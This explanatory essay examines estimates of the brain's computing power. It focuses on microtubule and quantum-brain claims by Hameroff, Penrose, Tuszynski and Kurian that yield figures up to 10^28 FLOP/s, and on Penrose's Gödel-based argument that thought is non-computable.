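# Microtubules, quantum-brain hypotheses and the highest estimates of brain compute

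## Brain compute estimates and the claims about microtubules

Brain compute is the computing power that would be enough to perform a human brain's cognitive tasks. Researchers usually state it in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), and most derive it from the number of nerve cells, the connections between them and the rate at which they signal. Microtubules are hollow protein tubes, about 25 nanometres wide, inside nerve cells and many other kinds of cell. A few scientists hold that these tubes process information too. The best known are Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, and Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford. If they are right, estimates based on nerve cells and their connections leave out most of the brain's information processing.

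AI Impacts (2015), a group that collects evidence for AI forecasts, found published estimates of brain compute ranging from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s and said some did not look credible even at first sight. The highest, from the physicist Jack Tuszynski, is based on a count of microtubule parts.

### Why forecasters want the number

People who forecast AI want to know when machines will be able to do what humans do, and the brain is their only working example. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, two early forecasters, tried to predict when computer hardware would match it, though both recognised that hardware is useless without the right software. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) explains a newer use for estimates of the brain's compute. Developers now produce much of their software by training,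 which means running a system many times. One image classifier needed about 10^10 operations to label a picture, while training it took about 10^19. An estimate of the compute needed to run a brain-like system therefore helps to estimate the compute needed to train one, and Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his figures for that purpose.

An error in the estimate of the brain's compute shifts the predicted date when computers will match it. In a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated when $1 million would first buy a machine of a given speed. For 10^15 FLOP/s, they got 2008 using the price trend for supercomputers and 2023 using the trend for ordinary computers. For 10^27 FLOP/s, they got 2052 and 2100. The specific years are no longer reliable, but the gap of 44 to 77 years gives some idea of how much the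 brain estimate matters.

A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in something like scientific notation. When Carlsmith wrote, a V100 graphics chip cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10^14 of these operations a second, while the Fugaku supercomputer cost about $1 billion and performed roughly 4 × 10^17. This measure ignores memory and the speed at which data move around a machine. Both can limit a real computer, but Carlsmith assumes they are adequate. An estimate of brain compute in these units describes how much arithmetic a computer would have to do in the brain's place, and doesn't imply that the brain itself does arithmetic.

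### Counting synapses

The brain contains around 100 billion neurons, the cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A neuron receives most of its signals on branches called dendrites and sends its own down a long fibre called the axon. Pumps in its membrane keep charged atoms at different concentrations inside and outside the cell, which creates a voltage across the membrane. If incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charge flows in, and a brief pulse called a spike travels down the axon. At the far end, the spike reaches synapses, the junctions with other cells, where it can trigger the release of chemical messengers that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. Modellers often represent the size of that change as a single number, the synaptic weight, which changes with learning.

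This simplification supplies the unit for the ordinary estimate. If a spike's arrival at a synapse amounts to adding one weight to a running total, a computer can reproduce it with about one operation, and what remains is to count arrivals. Carlsmith takes 10^11 neurons, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (1,000 to 10,000 for each neuron) and an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. At the two ends this gives:

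10^11 neurons × 10^3 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second = 10^13 arrivals per second

10^11 neurons × 10^4 synapses × 1 spike per second = 10^15 arrivals per second

If each arrival takes one operation, these totals are also the totals in FLOP/s. But a synapse may do more than add. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 50 operations per arrival to cover learning and the way a synapse filters its input over time. At 100 operations per arrival, the upper total rises to 10^17 FLOP/s. Most estimates used in AI forecasting lie between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith finds it plausible that an amount in this range would be enough to match the brain's task performance.

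The result is sensitive to its inputs, especially the firing rate. Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, a review of their own theory, assume 1,000 synapses per neuron and 100 signals a second at each, and arrive at 10^16 operations per second. *Consciousness Connects Our Brains to the Fundamental Level of the Universe*, an article that presents the same proposal, gives 10^18 as a best case, with 10,000 synapses per neuron and 1,000 signals a second. Carlsmith thinks many published estimates use rates that are too high. He also points out that the rough agreement among estimates of this kind is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all assume that spike arrivals are the right thing to count and would all be wrong if that assumption were false.

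### What microtubules are known to do

Proponents of microtubule computing count tubulins, the proteins from which cells assemble microtubules, because they consider the unit used in other brain compute estimates wrong, or at least far too coarse. Each tubulin consists of two joined halves and looks roughly like a peanut. Tubulins stack end to end in columns, and usually 13 columns side by side form a tube, so each tubulin in the wall has six nearest neighbours. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that one neuron contains about 10^9 tubulins.

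According to the Brain Preservation Foundation, conventional neuroscience holds that microtubules take part in cell division, organise the cell's interior, support transport within the cell, and help move cilia and flagella, the hair-like structures that some cells use to swim. During division, they form the spindle that pulls the chromosomes apart. In neurons, motor proteins travel along them, carrying materials from the cell body to distant synapses.

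Neurons do not divide once formed, so they can keep their microtubules indefinitely, while other cells repeatedly dismantle theirs. In dendrites, microtubules are short, point in both directions and are linked by other proteins. Hameroff and Penrose take the durability as a sign that microtubules store memories, and the links as a sign that they form networks that process information. They also point to Alzheimer's disease, in which a protein called tau comes off the microtubules and forms tangles as memory fails. But a neuron that could no longer supply its synapses would work badly whether or not its microtubules compute, so the disease does not favour their interpretation over the usual one.

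### Three claims that need separate treatment

Classical microtubule computing is the claim that tubulins act as ordinary switches. Hameroff recounts in *Orch OR* that he studied cell division in a cancer laboratory in the early 1970s and wondered whether the microtubule's lattice might be a molecular computer. By the early 1980s he was proposing that it was. In the simplest models, each tubulin has two states, and electrical forces from its neighbours determine its next state. Patterns then travel along the tube, collide and produce new patterns, as in a cellular automaton (a grid whose cells all update by one fixed rule). Part of the motivation is that the single-celled *Paramecium* swims, finds food and mates without synapses, so something inside the cell must be handling information. However, this doesn't single out microtubules from the cell's other components.

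Hameroff and Penrose multiply 10^9 tubulins per neuron by ten million switches per second to get 10^16 operations per second for one neuron, the same figure they had estimated for the entire brain by counting synaptic operations. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 10^27 operations per second. These operations are changes of state in a protein, so converting them to FLOP/s requires a further assumption about how much arithmetic each change represents. A forecaster who accepts the count and the conversion, and also believes that a machine would have to match the total, would conclude that human-level AI needs vastly more hardware and will come later.

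The idea of quantum computing in microtubules relies on superposition, a state that combines several possible configurations of a system, each with its own numerical weight. A measurement finds only one of them. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a qubit, the unit of quantum information, is a two-state system that can be in a superposition of both. Engineers build a quantum computer by entangling qubits, which means linking them so that one joint state describes them all. Decoherence is the loss of usable superposition through interaction with the surroundings. The Atlantic (2016), in an article on a different quantum-brain hypothesis, notes that a single photon hitting a qubit can be enough to destroy the whole state.

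The quantum claim is that tubulins hold joint superpositions and compute with them before they decohere. In the 2014 version, the superposed states are those of electrons in ring-shaped parts of the protein, and a qubit is a chain of such states that winds around the microtubule through many tubulins.

This claim does not imply a particular FLOP/s figure. The amount of ordinary computing needed to replace the microtubules would depend on how many qubits took part and what they were computing. Simulating 30 qubits by brute force on an ordinary computer means tracking about a billion weights, and each further qubit doubles that number, but quantum computers are known to have a large advantage only on certain kinds of problem. Sandberg and Bostrom's table of processing demands goes as high as 10^43 FLOP/s, for a simulation of single molecules, but has a question mark in the row for the quantum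 level. A forecaster who accepted the claim would have to consider whether AI must wait for quantum computers, which cannot be determined from a trend in FLOP/s. Carlsmith's estimates cover only non-quantum machines.

Orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR) grew out of Penrose's argument, in a 1989 book, that human understanding, particularly of mathematics, is non-computable, meaning that no algorithm can produce it. He proposed that superpositions collapse by themselves, through a process connected with gravity, and that this collapse brings something non-computable into physics. He had no candidate for where in the brain this could happen until Hameroff read the book and suggested microtubules. In *Orchestrated reduction of quantum coherence in brain microtubules*, Hameroff and Penrose then proposed that quantum coherence and self-collapse inside neurons are essential for consciousness.

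No program can solve a non-computable problem, however fast the machine. The textbook example is the halting problem, which is to work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. If human thought depends on something of this sort, no number of FLOP/s is enough, whether 10^15 or 10^28. Standard quantum computing would not help either, since an ordinary computer with enough time and memory can work out anything a quantum computer can. Proof of working qubits in microtubules would therefore not show that thought is non-computable. If thought is non-computable in this way, a forecaster should stop extrapolating hardware, at least for the abilities in question, and ask whether anyone can build a device that uses the same collapse.

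Evidence for one of these claims is therefore not automatically evidence for the others. Hameroff and Penrose write that the classical approach "faced a reductionist dead-end in dealing with consciousness", because more computation of the same kind did not explain experience. Their case for Orch OR is not an argument that an ordinary computer running at 10^27 FLOP/s would match a brain.

### What the brain does, what would be enough and what is required

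Carlsmith uses an analogy to illustrate a confusion found throughout this subject. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge over a river and can study only an old bridge. If the old bridge is made of brick, counting its bricks tells you a number that is enough, but not the smallest number that would be. If it is made of steel, it is unclear what "the equivalent number of bricks" would mean until someone says what the bricks are supposed to achieve.

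An estimate of brain compute may likewise describe what the brain does, how much compute would be enough to match its performance, or the least that could match it. The synapse count is meant to estimate what would be enough. The count of tubulin switches describes activity in the brain, if the switching happens at all, and the amount of activity depends on the unit chosen. A brain opens and closes far more ion channels in a second than it sends spikes through synapses. "You can't just pick a thing to count, and count it," Carlsmith writes. He gives the example of the V100 chip, which performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. Simulating every transistor in it would take far more, and nearly all of the extra computation would be wasted for ordinary purposes.

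Even if every tubulin did switch ten million times a second, AI would not necessarily have to match the brain's 10^27 switches a second. Carlsmith's working rule is that a process inside a cell matters to performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. Hameroff and Penrose do suggest ways microtubules might change these signals, for instance by influencing when a neuron fires or by steering supplies towards particular synapses. If they do, a computer would have to reproduce that influence, but this could take much less computation than reproducing every switch behind it.

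Explaining consciousness is a different aim from estimating the compute needed to perform tasks. Carlsmith defines a task by its inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a software problem and producing code that solves it within an hour. He does not ask whether the system that does this has any experience. Hameroff and Penrose mainly try to explain experience. Someone could agree with them that it arises in microtubules and still expect an unconscious computer to write the code, in which case an AI forecast need not change. Penrose's argument about understanding is harder to separate from task performance, because recognising that a piece of mathematics is true is also something people do, with an output that others can check.

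## How counts of molecular switches reach 10^28 operations per second

These estimates multiply the number of molecules, or of structures built from them, by the number of times each changes state per second. The results are enormous because brain cells contain a great many molecules and proponents assume that the changes are fast. The highest estimate AI Impacts found, 10^28 operations per second, comes from Tuszynski (2006), who set out the calculation in four sentences near the end of a talk and called the result conservative. He was estimating what the brain's cytoskeleton (the protein scaffolding inside its cells, which includes the microtubules) can do, and did not claim that a machine would need as much computing power to perform a person's tasks.

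### Tuszynski's calculation

Tuszynski starts with 100 kilobytes of information in each microtubule, which is 800,000 bits. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, read him as treating the state of each tubulin as one bit, so a microtubule would need 800,000 tubulins. According to *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, a tubulin contains eight units of the amino acid tryptophan and a micrometre of microtubule contains about 13,000, which implies roughly 1,600 tubulins per micrometre. A microtubule with 800,000 tubulins would therefore be about half a millimetre long. Shorter microtubules would hold less information unless each tubulin stored more than one bit.

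He then allows one gigabyte per neuron, which implies 10,000 such microtubules in each, and ten billion neurons. The states change, he says, on the order of nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Written out, the steps are:

10^5 bytes per microtubule × 10^4 microtubules = 10^9 bytes per neuron

10^9 bytes per neuron × 10^10 neurons = 10^19 bytes per brain

10^19 bytes × 10^9 changes per second = 10^28 per second

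Multiplying bytes by changes per second gives byte changes per second, but in the last line Tuszynski calls them "flops" without explanation. If each switch is a single tubulin holding one bit, a byte contains eight switches, and the same inputs give 8 × 10^28 changes of state per second. Using 10^11 neurons, as most other estimates do, would raise the total to nearly 10^30.

### Hameroff's changing inputs

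Hameroff counts tubulins directly. Hameroff, in *Quantum computation in brain microtubules?*, an article from 1998, took 10^7 tubulins per neuron and let each switch once a nanosecond:

10^7 tubulins × 10^9 switches per second = 10^16 per neuron

10^16 per neuron × 10^11 neurons = 10^27 per brain

*Consciousness Connects Our Brains to the Fundamental Level of the Universe* (2001) uses the same inputs. *Consciousness, Microtubules, & ‘Orch OR’* (Hameroff, 2014) uses the inputs from Hameroff's review with Penrose, which have a hundred times as many tubulins (10^9 per neuron) switching at a hundredth of the earlier rate (10^7 per second), so the totals are unchanged. *Consciousness, Cognition and the Neuronal Cytoskeleton* (Hameroff, 2022) keeps the slower rate but gives a range of 10^7 to 10^9 tubulins per cell and describes the earlier totals as upper values. Multiplying the low end of that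 range by the same rate gives 10^14 operations per second per neuron and 10^25 per brain.

The total stayed steady because the tubulin count rose while the rate fell. Combining the 1998 count with the 2014 rate would give 10^25 operations per second, and combining the 2014 count with the 1998 rate would give 10^29.

Hameroff's figures for the quantum version of the theory changed in a similar way. In 1998, he supposed that 10% of a neuron's 10^7 tubulins, or a million, might share a quantum state, and calculated that a conscious event lasting 25 milliseconds would involve about 20,000 neurons. In 2014, he used 0.1% of 10^9 tubulins, which is also a million per neuron, and again got 20,000 neurons.

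### How far each factor moves the total

The number of neurons matters least, since Tuszynski's 10^10 and Hameroff's 10^11 differ only by a factor of ten. It is less clear which cells to include. Hameroff's 2022 article also covers glia, the brain's other main class of cells, and Sandberg and Bostrom point out that every other cell type has microtubules too. If the presence of tubulin were enough for computation, the same multiplication would give the liver an enormous computing capacity.

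Estimates of tubulins per neuron differ by almost three orders of magnitude. Hameroff cites a 1994 study for 10^7, while Tuszynski's figure of one gigabyte implies 8 × 10^9.

Both men's totals also assume that every tubulin switches at every opportunity. Hameroff's shares of 10% and 0.1% describe quantum states rather than ordinary switching, but shares of that size would lower the total by one to three orders of magnitude. The physicist Herbert Fröhlich suggested that a supply of energy could make many molecules vibrate in step, and Hameroff uses this shared vibration as a clock for the tubulins. The clock sets when each tubulin may change, but the tubulins must still respond differently from one another to compute, because a thousand that always change together carry no more information than one.

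The switching rate is the weakest input. In 1998, Hameroff based the nanosecond figure on Fröhlich's theory and on the general finding that proteins make large movements in about 0.01 to 1 nanoseconds. But a protein that flexes this fast isn't necessarily a switch. A switch has to stay in one state long enough for its neighbours to respond, and then change in response to them. Hameroff also cites evidence that one half of a tubulin can tilt by about 30 degrees, but he doesn't give the speed. The computer simulation he reproduces assumed a time step of one nanosecond, so it can't serve as a measurement of the switching time.

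Researchers had observed much slower movements in real microtubules. *Consciousness Connects Our Brains to the Fundamental Level of the Universe* lists some of them, including kinks that travel past about 2,000 tubulins a second and vibrations at 100 to 650 cycles a second. These are mechanical movements of the tube, so they do not rule out faster electrical changes inside a tubulin. But if these movements were the relevant changes of state, the rate would be around 10^3 per second, six orders of magnitude below the calculation's rate. Hameroff's 2022 article cites reports that microtubules conduct electricity unusually well at certain much higher frequencies, but such a resonance would not show that individual tubulins store and update a state.

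| Factor | Low value | High value | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^10 | 10^11 | 1 order of magnitude |
| Tubulins per neuron | 10^7 | 8 × 10^9 | almost 3 |
| Share that switches | 0.1% | 100% | 3 |
| Changes per second | 10^3 | 10^9 | 6 |

Combining all the low values gives 10^17 changes of state a second, and combining all the high values gives nearly 10^30. Nobody has proposed the low combination as an estimate, but every value in it comes from the proponents' writings or follows from them. If tubulins do not act as switches, the total is zero.

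### Why a change of state is not a FLOP

If there were 10^27 tubulin switches per second, the arithmetic needed to reproduce them would depend on the model. In the simplest model, each tubulin has two states, and its next state depends on at most its own current state and those of its six neighbours, which have 128 possible combinations. A program could store the result for each combination and look it up at each update, using no floating-point operations. Adding up the forces from the six neighbours each time instead would take perhaps ten operations. For more realistic models of a cell's proteins, Sandberg and Bostrom allow 1,000 operations per variable at each step.

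A great many molecular changes may also add up to a single useful step. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, count what they call bio-ops, defined as elementary molecular changes that have a biological function, such as the making or breaking of a chemical bond. For the brain, they count the chemical messengers that cross synapses:

10^11 neurons × 10 firings per second × 10^3 synapses × 10^4 molecules = 10^19 bio-ops per second

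Counting the firing of neurons or synapses instead gives 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second, and counting only the information in spike trains gives a few times 10^12. The choice of unit changes the estimate by about seven orders of magnitude, even though the brain is doing the same thing in each case.

About 10,000 molecules deliver one signal at a single synapse. If each signal counts as 1 to 100 FLOPs, as Carlsmith estimates, each molecular event would count as 0.0001 to 0.01 of a FLOP. Each tubulin switch might count as a similar fraction or a much smaller one, depending on how many tubulins have to switch before the neuron behaves differently. Multiplying the number of tubulins by their switching rate does not account for this threshold.

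### Thagard's count of proteins

A count of molecular switches can include molecules other than tubulin. In *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation* (2002), Thagard, a philosopher at the University of Waterloo, argued that models of the mind should include the brain's chemistry as well as its electrical signals. He describes proteins as on-off switches. Cells can change a protein's state, for example by attaching a phosphate group, and a single enzyme can activate hundreds of molecules at the next stage of a reaction. Such switching is established biochemistry, so his starting point is much better supported than Hameroff's.

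In a table of earlier estimates, Sandberg and Bostrom list Thagard's as 10^23 FLOP/s, with up to 10^17 proteins as computing elements. That implies a million operations per second for each protein. The protein count doesn't fit well with Thagard's own figure of around a billion protein molecules in a typical cell. Across 10^11 neurons, that makes 10^20 proteins, and the same rate would give 10^26 FLOP/s. A million changes per second also looks fast compared with the chemical signalling he describes, in which a synapse causes a delay of half a millisecond and slower responses take seconds.

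Thagard wants to explain thinking, and does not argue that a machine must copy every protein. He compares models to maps, which need more or less detail depending on their use, and does not want molecular models to replace coarser ones.

Apart from Thagard's and Tuszynski's, the processing figures in the table of earlier estimates are far lower, between about 10^12 and 10^18. Sandberg and Bostrom converted the units to FLOP/s where they could. Kurzweil got 2 × 10^16 by assuming 200 calculations a second at each of 10^14 connections. Moravec compared the retina with computer programs that process images, scaled the result up to the whole brain and got 10^14 instructions a second. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle estimated 2 × 10^15 from the energy that nerve signals use.

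### The cost of simulating matter

Sandberg and Bostrom's own table of processing demands also includes numbers as high as 10^27, but there they are estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a brain, which means reproducing its internal workings as well as its behaviour in software. Sandberg and Bostrom did not know how much detail an emulation would need, so they made estimates for several levels of detail.

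| Level of detail | What the computer tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 10^11 neurons and 10^15 connections | 10^18 |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 10^16 variables | 10^22 |
| Small molecules | 10^18 concentrations | 10^25 |
| Proteins as well | 10^19 concentrations | 10^26 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^20 variables | 10^27 |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10^21 variables | 10^30 |
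| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^43 |

The calculation for protein complexes assumes 10^20 variables, each updated 10,000 times a second at 1,000 FLOPs per update, for a total of 10^27 FLOP/s. To simulate single molecules, a computer would have to track 10^25 of them in steps of a millionth of a nanosecond. At 1,000 FLOPs per molecule per step, this requires 10^43 FLOP/s.

These totals estimate the computation needed to simulate matter at a chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom do not claim that the brain performs 10^43 operations per second, or that a machine would need that many to think. A similar table for a liver or a glass of water would end with a similarly large number.

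The match between their 10^27 and Hameroff's is therefore a coincidence. His figure is the number of switches he believes the brain performs, while theirs is the arithmetic a computer would do to keep track of proteins, whether or not those proteins process any information. Their main conclusion concerns models of the brain's electrical activity, which need far less compute, at 10^22 FLOP/s. They expected emulation of a human brain to be possible before the middle of the century if that level of detail is enough.

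### From qubits to ordinary operations

Sandberg and Bostrom convert the quantum claim separately. They assume, for the sake of argument, that each microtubule stores one qubit, and they estimate that the brain has 10^16 microtubules. If all of these shared one quantum state, the brain would be a single quantum computer with 10^16 qubits. If microtubules shared a state only within each cell, the brain would be 10^11 connected quantum computers of about 130,000 qubits each.

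However, their inputs do not give 10^16. They use 7.1 microtubules per square micrometre of cross-section, an average length of 768.9 micrometres, and neurons that fill a thirtieth of the brain's volume. For a brain of about 1.4 litres, this gives roughly 4 × 10^11 microtubules, or four per neuron. That seems implausibly low, since Tuszynski's calculation implies 10,000 per neuron, so one of the inputs is probably wrong. The number of qubits is therefore very uncertain, even if microtubules do hold qubits.

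The uncertainty matters because the cost of copying a quantum computer on an ordinary one can grow exponentially. Each further qubit doubles the list of weights, so *n* qubits need 2^*n* of them, and one operation on one qubit can change every weight in the list. Updating a weight takes roughly ten FLOPs, so for a brute-force simulation:

FLOP/s ≈ 10 × 2^*n* × quantum operations per second

Simulating 30 qubits on an ordinary computer, at a million quantum operations a second, would take about 10^16 FLOP/s, a typical estimate for the entire brain. Simulating 70 qubits would take about 10^28 FLOP/s, as much as Tuszynski's total. For 130,000 qubits, the number of weights has more than 39,000 digits, so no ordinary computer could store them.

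This is the worst case, in which all the qubits are entangled. When qubits form separate groups, the numbers of weights needed for each group are added instead of multiplied. If each of 10^11 neurons had 20 entangled qubits and no quantum link to its neighbours, a computer would need about a million weights per neuron, or 10^17 in total. With four qubits per neuron, it would need only 16 weights per neuron. Some restricted kinds of quantum computation are also easy to simulate even when many qubits are entangled.

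The 2^*n* weights do not amount to 2^*n* useful calculations, because a measurement finds only one of the combined states. A quantum algorithm is faster only if it can make the weights of wrong answers cancel, and researchers know how to arrange this for a limited range of problems. Quantum algorithms can factor a large number vastly faster than the best known ordinary method. They can search an unsorted list of a trillion entries in on the order of a million steps instead of a trillion, a large gain but much less than an exponential one. *Consciousness Connects Our Brains to the Fundamental Level of the Universe* credits quantum computers with "a nearly infinite parallel computational ability", but its examples are also searches and factoring.

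Much of what brains do looks different from factoring. In 1998, Hameroff illustrated the proposal with a person who glimpses a familiar face and has to decide whether it belongs to Amy, Betty or Carol. He suggested that the three possibilities superpose in the microtubules until one is selected, and that a brain could superpose an immense number of possibilities. But an ordinary computer can compare a face with three stored ones in turn, so even if the brain did use qubits here, a machine would not have to simulate them to get the name right.

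### Kurian's estimate for living matter

The most recent large estimate comes from *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe* (Kurian 2025, *Science Advances*), which calculates an upper limit on computation by all life whose cells have a nucleus, including plants, fungi and animals. Kurian focuses on tryptophan rather than spikes. Tryptophan absorbs ultraviolet light and occurs in regular arrays in microtubules and other protein fibres. When many tryptophan molecules share one absorbed photon, they can re-emit it faster than a single molecule would, an effect called superradiance. Kurian treats this fast change of state as a logical operation.

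He compares its speed with a limit from quantum mechanics, the Margolus–Levitin theorem. A system with average energy *E* above its lowest state needs at least the time πħ/2*E* to move to a fully distinguishable state, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For the energy of an ultraviolet photon, this permits about 10^15 changes a second. Calculations of how long the superradiant states last, together with measurements on protein fibres, lead Kurian to an upper bound of about 10^13. He then assumes 465 billion tonnes of carbon in the organisms concerned, a billionth of a gram of carbon per cell, and 100 superradiant fibres in each cell:

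5 × 10^26 cells × 100 fibres × 10^13 operations per second ≈ 5 × 10^41 per second

Kurian rounds this to 10^41. He assumes 1,000 fibres in each neuron's axon, which gives 10^27 operations a second for a human brain with 10^11 neurons. The familiar number again comes from a different count, that of light emissions.

The estimate is an upper bound on how fast the fibres could run if something kept exciting them, and gives little information about how fast they do run. At one ultraviolet photon per operation, 10^41 operations a second would take about 7 × 10^22 watts, some 400,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Lloyd and Reilly, who wrote their paper after trying to verify Kurian's results, divide the energy that photosynthesis captures by the energy of a chemical bond and get 10^33 to 10^35 bio-ops a second for all life. *Life's Energy and Information* reports an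 earlier estimate of 10^35 bits a second, also based on photosynthesis.

The physical premise has some experimental support. *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures* (Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues, 2024), which Kurian co-authored, reports that assembled microtubules emit a larger share of the ultraviolet light they absorb than separate tubulins do. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* gives the shares as about 17.6% and 6.8%. The superradiant states that span more than 100,000 tryptophans are theoretical predictions. The measurements concern how the molecules share and release energy, and they do not show that a cell supplies inputs to this process or uses its outputs.

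Kurian's total also extends superradiance to fibres in which nobody has observed it. *Morphological computational capacity of Physarum polycephalum* (2025), which he co-authored, applies the same reasoning to a slime mould whose vein network consists mainly of other proteins, actin and myosin. Experiments had not yet found superradiance in its actin fibres, so the paper describes the bound as "predicted and prospective".

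## The argument from mathematics that thought cannot be computed

Penrose argues that no number of operations per second would be enough to reproduce human thought, because mathematicians can recognise truths that no algorithm could establish. He bases this on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of starting assumptions, called axioms, and rules for deriving further statements from them, all stated so exactly that a machine could check any proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which covers the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. A program can list everything a formal system proves, and any program that prints mathematical statements by fixed rules can be rewritten as a formal system,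 so limits on what formal systems can prove also apply to what such programs can print.

Gödel found a way to code statements and proofs as numbers, so that a claim about what a system can prove becomes a claim about numbers, which the system itself can express. For any system F that includes basic arithmetic, he constructed a statement G(F) that amounts to "F does not prove this statement". If F proved G(F), it could also confirm that the proof exists, and so would prove that G(F) is provable. That is the negation of G(F), so F would be inconsistent. If F is consistent, then, it does not prove G(F). That is what G(F) states, so G(F) is true. No consistent system of this kind can prove every truth of arithmetic.

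F can prove that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true. If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G(F), which it cannot do. So a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem. The logician Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, points out that G(F) is equivalent to the statement that F is consistent. A person who claims to see that G(F) is true is therefore claiming to see that F is consistent.

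Penrose uses a version about programs, which goes back to Alan Turing. All the programs that take one number as input can be listed as C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on. Let A be a program that stops on the pair (q, n) only to certify that C_q runs forever on n. A is sound if everything it certifies is true. Running A on (n, n) depends only on n, so this procedure is itself on the list, say as C_k. Running A on (k, k) is then the same computation as running C_k on k. If this computation stopped, A would have falsely certified that it runs forever. So if A is sound, the computation does run forever, and A can never certify that it does. Anyone who knows that A is sound therefore knows something that A cannot establish.

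Penrose uses the term "P-sentence" for a statement that a particular computation never stops. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is equivalent to a P-sentence, because a program could search for an exception and stop only if it found one.

### From Lucas to Penrose

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the philosopher J.R. Lucas (1961) argued that Gödel's theorem rules out any mechanical model of the mind. A machine has a definite set of starting assumptions and types of operation, so someone could write down its workings as proofs in a formal system. That system has a Gödel sentence, which a person can see is true but the machine cannot produce as true. An engineer could add the sentence to the machine, but that would create a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine with a rule for adding Gödel sentences endlessly would have one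 it could not produce. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent must first propose a definite machine, and Lucas then finds something it cannot do.

Penrose's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) is similar. In outline:

1. Suppose that mathematicians decide what is true by following an algorithm A.
2. Every step of a proof must come down to something simple and obvious, so mathematicians could come to know A and see that it is sound.
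3. If A is sound, there is a true P-sentence that A cannot establish.
4. Anyone who sees that A is sound can see that this P-sentence is true.
5. Mathematicians can therefore establish something that A cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he states the conclusion more carefully: mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" algorithm. He also adds an argument that does not require anyone to inspect the algorithm and see that it is sound:

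1. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method of proof open to human mathematicians. For short, "I am F".
2. These methods are sound, so F is sound. F′, which is F with the extra assumption "I am F", is sound too, because adding a true statement to a sound system keeps it sound.
3. G(F′) is therefore true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. But I have just worked out that G(F′) is true by assuming that I am F, and F′ is supposed to contain everything I can work out from that assumption.
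6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning rules out any other formal system.

The journal *Psyche* ran a symposium on the book in 1995. In his reply to its nine contributors, Penrose (1996) calls this the central new argument and complains that only the philosopher David Chalmers had addressed it in detail.

If no computer could do what mathematicians do, then no computer could fully simulate the physics of their brains. The known laws of physics appear to allow such a simulation, so Penrose looks for a process that no computer could simulate in a new theory of how quantum states collapse.

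### Why more computing power would not help

Gödel's theorem applies to machines of any speed. A faster machine would list the theorems of F sooner, but the list would be the same, and G(F) would not be on it. So if Penrose is right, no amount of compute is enough to match a mathematician, and a very high estimate would misrepresent his claim.

Quantum computers of the kind engineers are building would not help either, since an ordinary computer with enough time and memory can simulate them. It can even reproduce the random results of measurement if it has a source of randomness. Mapping Ignorance's *On the quantum theory of consciousness*, a critical blog article from 2015, credits the physicist David Deutsch with proving the two equivalent in 1985. Hameroff disputed this in the comments, citing Shor's algorithm, the quantum method for factoring large numbers. But that algorithm only makes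 factoring faster. Factoring is already computable, because an ordinary computer can factor any number by trying one divisor after another.

Penrose's argument therefore needs physics that departs radically from standard quantum mechanics. Turing imagined an "oracle", a device that would immediately determine whether any given program stops. No computer can do this, but Penrose accepts that his reasoning also excludes a mind that works like a computer with an oracle, or like one with a stronger oracle that determines whether programs using the first oracle stop, and so on through a long series of stronger oracles. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Can computers become conscious?*, his reply to Penrose at a 2016 symposium, sees no reason to accept that any physical process can solve non-computable problems. He adds that an oracle seems just as "robotic" as an ordinary computer, so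 it would not make consciousness less mysterious.

### Could mathematicians recognise their own algorithm?

The 1989 argument depends on the premise that mathematicians could know their algorithm and see that it is sound. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) replies that the algorithm might be as complicated as a simulation of the entire brain. It could be rewritten as axioms and rules, but a single "rule" might then be as hard to understand as the brain process it came from. Published proofs can consist of simple steps even if the process that finds and judges them is complicated.

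Chalmers points out that if neuroscientists discovered the algorithm behind human mathematical reasoning by examining brains, this would not produce the contradiction Penrose needs. The discovery would rely on observations from outside F, the formal system that represents the algorithm, and Gödel's theorem only prevents F from using its own resources to prove that it is consistent.

Penrose accepts that such an algorithm is logically possible but finds it far-fetched. Our ancestors had no use for advanced mathematics, so he doubts that natural selection could have produced an algorithm for it. He thinks evolution instead favoured a general capacity for understanding, and that this capacity is not computational. According to Aaronson, Penrose relied on this argument in his 2016 talk and suggested dropping Gödel's theorem. But evolution could also have produced a general capacity that is computational,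 and without the theorem Penrose needs another reason to exclude that possibility.

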